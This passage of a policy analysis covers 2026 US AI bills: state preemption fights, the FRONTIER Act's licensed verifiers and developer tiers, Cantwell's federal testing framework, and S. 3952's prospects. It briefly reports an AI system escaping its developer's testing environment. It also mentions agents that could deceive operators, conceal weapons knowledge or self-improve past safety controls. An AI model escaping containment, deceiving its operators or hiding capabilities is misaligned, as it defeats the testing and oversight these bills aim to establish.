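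Safety groups objected at once. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the minimum protection states now offer into a federal maximum. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but thought it offered too little to justify limiting the states. Both men had endorsed S. 3952, which leaves state laws alone. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project also strongly opposed the draft.

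Supporters of preemption worry that developers will face many sets of rules for one model. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation argues that conflicting requirements could force companies to build separate products for different states, or keep them out of some states. This argument is stronger for rules on training than for rules on use, because a company can fairly easily switch off a chatbot feature in one state but can't train a different version of a frontier model for each state.

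Even so, more than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a bipartisan letter against the preemption provision, according to King.

### The center drops out of the bargain

Obernolte and Trahan responded on July 23 by introducing a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would preempt new state rules only on matters such as audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models. It does not include the provisions that would put the center into law, which are now in a separate bill, H.R. 9363.

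The auditing job went to a new official, an under secretary of commerce for AI security, whom the Commerce secretary would appoint. Under U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), this official would license "independent verification organizations". The rules depend on the developer's size:

| Developer | Threshold over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | None | Report on new models and serious safety incidents |
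| Large | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Also publish and follow a risk framework; have a third party check compliance every year |
| Very large | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Also have a licensed organization judge whether the safety measures are adequate |

A company could pass the compliance audit by faithfully following a weak safety plan. The licensed organization, however, would have to decide whether the plan itself was good enough. It would weigh a model's expected benefits against its catastrophic risks and report every six months. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Commerce secretary could suspend its development or release.

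A very large developer would still choose its own verifier, so it might still be tempted to hire a lenient one. To limit this, the bill would require verifiers to be independent of the AI industry. The under secretary would also have to revoke a verifier's license if models it had verified turned out to be too dangerous, unless the verifier had found the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make.

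King, who supports the bill, points out two gaps. A research company could spend far more than $10 billion and escape the strictest tier because it had no revenue. The bill also defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, and the under secretary could raise the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but not lower it. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, the law would not cover those models.

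The new version won over some critics. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI had called the June draft "net-negative as written", but King quotes him describing the July bill as "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". Carson's group, ARI, also thought the July bill was an improvement, but still objected to the preemption and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations.

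The sponsors argued, in part, that the FRONTIER Act was urgent. In the announcement of the bill, Republican Erin Houchin cited an AI system that had escaped its developer's testing environment that week (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Democrat Suhas Subramanyam later pushed for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing AI systems (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In September the bill was still pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*). The Science Committee also has jurisdiction over part of it, so it faces one more hurdle than H.R. 9363 did.

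S. 3952 would not override state laws or impose duties on developers, so it avoids the objections that forced Obernolte and Trahan to rewrite their own bill. But it offers nothing to lawmakers negotiating over preemption or developers' duties. Republicans who want preemption may prefer to hold popular measures, such as a charter for the center, for a package that needs Democratic votes, and Democrats who want audits have a similar reason to wait. The July split probably helps, because it shows that at least the leading House negotiators no longer treat the center as something to trade for votes.

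### Cantwell's framework

On October 7, Cantwell released principles for a law much tougher than S. 3952. She had already moved in this direction by July 30. At a hearing that day, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Democratic News* (2026), she said the federal government must lead the testing of frontier models, with help from the national laboratories and experts in cybersecurity, biodefense and nuclear security.

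The framework has six points and no legislative text. As described in Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), it covers:

- the safety of frontier models;
- "defensive AI" to protect against AI-powered cyberattacks, including help for state and local governments;
- children's use of AI products;
- money for training workers;
- the use of AI in "consequential decisions";
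- the American role in setting international standards.

The first point would change the center's work most. NIST would set standards for frontier models, including open-source ones, to address risks such as loss of control and agents escaping from secure tests. Covered models would have to go through "continuous" testing by the government and outside groups, and independent auditors would confirm that developers were complying. Closer scrutiny would apply to systems with dangerous capabilities and to those able to improve themselves in ways that might bypass safety controls.

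A Democratic committee aide told Roll Call that government experts would be best placed to test whether a model can help design a biological or nuclear weapon, since that takes national security expertise. The aide said outside testers might be better at finding out whether AI agents deceive their operators. This division makes sense, but the two groups would need to share their results, because a model that deceives its operators could also conceal its weapons knowledge.

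Developers would also have to disclose potential risks and report safety incidents. These would include "unsafe recursive self-improvement", meaning that a model develops itself or other models without human instruction.

This goes well beyond S. 3952, which would leave testing voluntary. Under the October framework, a developer that refused a test or ignored NIST's standards could be breaking the law. The aide said the penalties were undecided and might be civil or criminal, depending on the violation.

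The framework would also have NIST write rules that developers must follow, which could make them less willing to share secrets with the center. Cantwell could reduce this risk by giving enforcement to another part of the government, much as the FRONTIER Act gives licensing to a new under secretary. The center could then design and run tests without deciding what happens to a company that fails one.

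Majority Leader John Thune, a Republican, has said he is working on an AI bill, but Cantwell is not part of those negotiations. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, wants a role for "independent judges" of AI safety and a federal standard that deals with the "burgeoning patchwork of state laws". Agreement on outside auditors may be possible, but agreement on preempting state laws would be harder, for the same reasons as in the House.

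### Where S. 3952 stands

Young introduced S. 3952 in the Senate in February, and it was referred to committee the same day. In July it was still in committee with no further action listed, and it does not appear to have had a markup since. It also does not seem to have a House companion, a matching bill that would let both chambers work on the same text. The closest House bill is H.R. 9363, but the two bills differ on the center's name, mission, funding and lifespan, so negotiators would have to merge them.

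The Senate could still pass the bill quickly by unanimous consent, but a single senator's objection would block that. Cruz helped keep the previous version out of the year-end defense bill in 2024. The sponsors' changes since then may have softened his opposition, but he has not brought the bill to a vote in his committee.

That leaves the annual defense authorization, which Congress usually passes and which often carries unrelated bills. The law that ordered NIST to write its AI risk framework passed this way. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each approved a version (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Congress was still working on the final text in early December, and it is unclear whether it will include the center.

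It would not be unusual for a defense bill to put an existing program into law. The Senate version, as listed by Bill Sponsor, would do this for the Pentagon's research security program and its science, technology and innovation board. But the center belongs to the Commerce Department, so defense negotiators would normally want agreement from the committees that oversee it, which in the Senate again means agreement from Cruz.

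If negotiators did add the center, they might well choose Obernolte's text over Young's. It is much shorter and mainly about national security, and a House committee has already approved it with no votes against. That choice would put the center into law but leave out the testbeds, datasets and prizes in S. 3952.

### After January 3

S. 3952, H.R. 9363 and the FRONTIER Act will lapse on January 3, when this Congress ends, unless they become law first. Their sponsors could then reintroduce them under new numbers, but committees would have to start over. The House Science Committee's 29–0 vote would still be evidence that the idea has support, but it would not move a new bill closer to a floor vote.

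Democrats won the Senate in the midterm elections with at least 51 seats, according to Scripps News' *Democrats win control of U.S. Senate, reclaiming majority from Republicans* (2026), and also won the House, according to KIRO 7's *Election 2026* (2026). Cantwell, who chaired the Commerce Committee when it approved the first version of the bill, is in line to chair it again. Cruz would lose control of the committee's agenda and most likely become its senior Republican, though like any senator he could still hold up a bill that needed unanimous consent.

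The bill's two main sponsors, Young and Cantwell, have terms that run past January, so they can revive it. Hickenlooper's seat was on the ballot in November. Blackburn, who ran for governor of Tennessee, was expected to resign from the Senate if she won. The bill would then lose one of its two Republican sponsors, and an influential one, since she has chaired the Commerce subcommittee on consumer protection, technology and data privacy.

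Cantwell's return to the chair makes a committee vote on the center much more likely next year, though the vote may be on a different bill. The committee aide said her framework could become several bills, so she could first advance one that puts the center into law and argue about compulsory testing later. Or she could put everything in one bill and use the center's popularity to attract votes.

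The first approach is more likely to produce a law soon. Most contested bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats with 51 seats would still need nine Republican votes, and Trump would have to sign the bill. A bill like S. 3952 fits his preference for voluntary commitments, but a bill that let the government test models without the developer's consent would not.

A separate charter has a drawback. The center is one of the few parts of AI policy on which the parties agree, and once its charter has passed, Democrats who want compulsory testing might find it harder to win Republican votes for the rest. Cantwell will also have to decide how quickly to act. After the first version lapsed in January 2025, its sponsors took almost fourteen months to introduce the second, and during that time the Commerce Department renamed the center and rewrote its mission.
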